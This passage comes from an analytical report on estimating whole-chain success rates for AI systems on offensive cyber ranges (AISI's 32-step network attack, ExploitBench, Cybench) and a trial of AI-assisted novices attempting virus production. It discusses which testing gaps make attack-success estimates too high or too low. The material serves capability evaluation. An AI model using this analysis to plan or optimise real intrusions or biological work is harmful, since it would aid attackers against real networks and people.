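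Without the assumption, most of the benefit of testing milestones separately disappears. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a bound by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) for software built from separately tested components, which allows the components' failures to depend on each other in any way. Applying this bound to the forty failed tests, treating milestone successes as component failures, gives an upper limit of about 9% on the chance of completing the task in one run. Forty failed full runs would give roughly the same limit, which is about 1,500 times the limit of 1 in 16,600.

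Evaluators can partly check the assumption at milestones that a system sometimes reaches on its own. They can compare its success rate from those states with its rate from prepared ones, and let some runs keep their memory after a failure. If the system does better from states it reached itself, or after a failure it remembers, the prepared-state rate is not a safe upper limit. Evaluators can't compare the two kinds of state when a system has never passed the first milestone, as in the record of forty failures, because it has reached no later states on its own.

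## Step scores compared with measured whole-chain results

For a few tasks, researchers have measured both how often people or AI systems complete the parts and how often they complete the whole. Højmark and colleagues did this with short computer tasks, and other studies used simulated cyberattacks and work in a biology laboratory. The published totals are enough to try some rules for combining step rates, though the studies weren't designed to test them.

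### AISI's 32-step network

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed the attack before. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

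The newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs in May, was not necessarily better than the older one. Two identical systems that each succeed about 45% of the time would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons.

Later results come from a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By August, the two most capable models had finished 6 and 7 of 10 runs, and the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps.

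Mythos Preview's April average of 22 out of 32 steps, or 69%, understates its success rate at each step because it counts steps the model never reached as failures. A run that stops after 18 steps has failed at most one step, but the average treats all of the remaining 14 as failures. Using 69% as the success rate for each of the 32 steps would predict about six completions in a million runs, but the model completed three in ten.

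The chain rule requires the number of steps passed divided by the number attempted. Mythos Preview passed about 220 steps across ten runs, seven of which ended early. If each of those seven runs ended with one failed step, the model attempted about 227 steps and passed 97% of them. Raising this rate to the 32nd power gives 37%, close to the measured 30%. The table repeats both calculations for other models, assuming that the 28.5-step average covers the same twenty runs as the 6 and 7 completions.

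| Model | Runs finished | Average steps | Estimate from share of all steps | Estimate from steps attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 1 in 4 billion | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 1 in 600 million | 19% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 | 1 in 160,000 | 37% |
| Two leading models, August | 13 of 20 | 28.5 | 2% | 68% |

The last column uses results from the same full runs, so it is not a forecast. It assumes that every step is equally hard, and its values are slightly above the measured rate each time.

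The reason seems to be that failures come late. If all 32 steps had the same success rate, that rate would have to be 0.963 for 30% of runs to finish. Runs would then complete 18 steps on average, but the observed average was 22. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs completed about 18 steps each, while a constant rate would give about 12. A gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, but the other models show the same pattern. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps when a constant rate would have given 12, and the two leading models averaged 28.5 when it would have given 26.

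Later steps may be harder, mistakes may build up, or runs may reach the 100-million-token limit before finishing. Differences between good and bad runs can't explain the pattern alone, because the bad runs would fail early and pull the average down.

### Partial progress and completion

The average number of steps a system completes is a poor guide to how often it finishes the whole chain. With an average of 22 out of 32 steps, the completion rate could be zero, if every run stops after step 22, or 69%, if every run either finishes or fails at the first step.

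The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as nearly completing the simulation. An average of 28.5 steps can give that impression even when runs don't typically end near that point. Of the twenty runs in the table, thirteen would have finished, and the other seven would have stopped after an average of 22 steps.

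A model can also earn a partial score well above zero without ever completing a task. On ExploitBench, which measures how far models get in turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% but reached the most serious outcome on none of the 41 tasks. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar result for GLM-5.2, which often completed an early stage of a challenge but solved none of the challenges in one suite.

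The point where a system stops also doesn't show what it lacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Starting it from a prepared state just past the stall would help separate the two. If it then moved quickly through the next steps, it would be more likely that it had lacked the skill for one step.

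The April version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so the failure was not evidence about its skill at attacking the equipment. Giving the later steps a success rate of zero would count them as failures when the model never tried them.

### Isolated expert tasks

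AISI also tests individual skills on separate tasks. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%.

These scores are not success rates for the range's steps. Raising 0.73 to the 32nd power gives about 4 in 100,000, which is far too low, mostly because the tasks and steps differ in size. The range's steps would take an expert about 38 minutes each on average, while some of AISI's separate tasks take eight hours or more. If the expert tasks were independent and equally difficult, Mythos Preview would have succeeded at four in a row about as often as it finished the range in April.

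A model could also score 73% by always solving about three quarters of the tasks and never solving the rest. Its chance of completing an attack would then depend on which skills the attack needed. The 70-task set that AISI uses for comparisons over time also has only eight expert-level tasks, so one task can move the expert-level average by more than 12 percentage points.

Other scores from the same collection lead to estimates that are too high. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest separate tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. An analyst who treated a 20-hour attack as two or three such tasks in a row would predict almost certain success, well above the 30% and 60% that AISI measured. The estimate can therefore be thousands of times too low or nearly twice too high, depending on which tasks the analyst uses as steps.

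The separate scores seem to give some indication of how models perform on the range. GPT-5.4, which scored about 52%, had not finished it when Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. But the two leading models' scores and completion counts are too close to show which would do better at the whole attack.

### What the range leaves out

Even the measured completion rate applies only to AISI's simulated network, which differs from a real company's in ways that make the attack easier. The model starts with access to the network, and the network's designers built in a path to the goal. There are no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed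 against well-defended ones.

Suppose defenders had a 2% chance of noticing and stopping the attack after each of the 32 steps. Only 52% of otherwise successful attempts would escape them, and Mythos Preview's completion rate would fall from 30% to 16%. If only one attempt in five also got the initial access that AISI supplies, the rate would fall to 3%. Analysts can't estimate the per-step chance of being stopped from attempts on the range, because the range doesn't penalize detectable actions and so gives a model no incentive to avoid them.

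The attack path built into a range may matter just as much. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra left most of the benchmark's medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the most difficult group. The challenges differ from AISI's ranges in too many ways to isolate the effect of a planted path, but attacking a real system includes finding a way in, whereas the designers of a range largely provide one.

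### A laboratory trial with novices

When a person does the work with an AI system's help, the step score has to be the success rate of the two together. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

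The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The reported differences and ratios give these counts:

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
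| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

Multiplying the three core rates gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, well below the measured 5.2% and 6.6%. Part of the gap comes from counting cell culture twice. Participants had to complete it before they could attempt virus production, and the virus-production rate is calculated over everyone in the group, so it already counts people who failed at cell culture as failures. Multiplying only the cloning and virus-production rates gives 2.8% and 2.2%. At those rates, there would have been about four completions across both groups, but there were nine.

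Positive dependence between tasks probably explains most of the remaining gap. Nine of the 23 people who produced the virus (39%) also completed the cloning task, compared with 17% of all participants. Attendance was one shared cause. Only four of the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions completed cell culture, compared with 91 of the other 128. But leaving out those 25 raises the expected number of completions only from 3.8 to 4.4, so participants must have differed in other ways too. Statistical models that let participants vary in skill also predicted held-out results much better than models that did not.

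Hong and colleagues made a step-based estimate when they planned the trial. They assumed success rates for the three tasks and a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, which gave whole-sequence rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Simply multiplying the assumed rates would have given 13% and 31%. Allowing for dependence was right in principle, but it moved the estimates further from the measured results because the assumed rates were far too high. The researchers expected 58.5% of the internet group to complete cloning and 42% to produce the virus, but 18% and 12% did. Their figure for cell culture, 53%, was close to the measured 55%.

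### What nine completions can show

The whole-sequence result doesn't rule out that AI helped. The AI group had four successes and the internet group had five. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because the internet group succeeded so rarely, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

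A statistical model chosen after the trial combines all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The interval makes very large effects from mid-2025 AI models look unlikely for novices like these, but it is also consistent with AI having no effect or slightly lowering the success rate.

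The estimate of 1.42 describes an imagined typical task, and AI's apparent effect varied between the real ones, so an analyst shouldn't cube it to predict that AI nearly triples the chance of completing the sequence. Success was 1.25 times as common with AI as without it in cell culture, 1.54 times as common in virus production and 0.85 times as common in cloning. Multiplying the cloning and virus-production ratios, which already include cell culture, predicts a ratio of 1.3 for the whole sequence. The measured ratio was lower, at 0.79, but nine completions are too few to show a real difference between the two.

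The AI group also did better on more detailed measures of progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 procedural steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because a participant who gets further in a task is counted at every step along the way. The exception was the last step of cloning, the hardest task to help with. The models often gave wrong answers there, and participants with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the others but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

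The completion rate also only partly measures success on the whole chain. Participants worked on some tasks in parallel, with unlimited attempts, and did not have to carry their own results from one task to the next. The researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so mistakes in a participant's cloning could not affect that step. They also provided the laboratory and materials. The 5.2% and 6.6% rates are therefore probably higher than similar novices would achieve on a complete project in the same eight weeks. Stronger models or more practised users could raise the rates.

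### Guided and unguided runs in Cybench

An older set of results shows what happens when evaluators break up a task for the AI system. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, collected 40 tasks from professional security competitions and wrote a series of questions for each, leading towards the solution. They compared three measures: the share of these subtasks that a model answered correctly, the share of tasks it solved after working through the questions, and the share it solved without them. Each model had one attempt:

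| Model | Subtasks answered | Tasks solved with guidance | Tasks solved without |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 46.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |

The models are long out of date, but the gap between the columns still shows that subtask scores are a poor guide to whole-task success. o1-preview answered the most subtasks but solved only four of the 40 tasks without guidance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven. Multiplying subtask scores also gives a poor estimate. A 43.9% success rate on each of five subtasks would give a 1.6% chance of answering them all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about ten times that share of the tasks, because easy tasks tend to have several easy subtasks.

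A wrong answer to a subtask did not end the run, so subtask scores are not conditional success probabilities. In one example, GPT-4o got the second of five questions wrong but answered the other three and then solved the task. The wording of the third question revealed the answer to the second. Requiring every subtask to be correct would have counted this run as a failure, but scoring only the solution would have credited GPT-4o with more than it had worked out.

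Guidance raised the average share of tasks solved across all eight models only from 9.7% to 10.9%. Four models did better with it, three did worse and one did the same. The questions supplied useful context, but guided runs followed a fixed route and allowed only five actions for each subtask, including the last, while unguided runs allowed 15 actions in any order. The limits on guided runs may have cancelled much of the help. One task is 2.5 percentage points of a model's score, so some of the changes could also be due to chance.

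When the researchers gave GPT-4o three attempts and counted the best, its unguided score rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, and its guided score from 17.5% to 22.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score stayed at 17.5%.

### Which way the errors run

A step-based estimate can be close to the actual success rate because its errors cancel. In the running example, the product of the step scores is 0.31. If the tests leave out a sixth step that succeeds half the time, but a person repairs half of all failures at the other five, the actual rate is 0.29. The estimate would look accurate when compared with full attacks, but it would be inaccurate for an attacker who worked without help or had already completed the missing step.

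The table shows how much each common error could matter on its own when the estimate is 0.31. The sizes of the errors are invented, but their directions follow from how each error arises.

| Cause of error | Estimate is | Example | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests supply context that attackers lack | Too high | Every step score is 0.05 too high | 0.22 |
| Prepared states are cleaner than real ones | Too high | Third step succeeds 40% of the time from real states, not 60% | 0.21 |
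| Tests have no defenders | Too high | Defenders stop 10% of attempts after each of the first four steps | 0.20 |
| Tests omit a step | Too high | The missing step succeeds half the time | 0.16 |
| Scores cover single tries | Too low | Attackers get a second independent try at the third step | 0.44 |
| Tests force one route | Too low | Half the attempts that fail the third step find another way to the fourth | 0.41 |
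| Tests allow no human help | Too low | A person repairs half of all failures | 0.58 |
| Analysts ignore positive dependence | Too low | Half the attackers are 0.1 better at every step and half are 0.1 worse | 0.36 |
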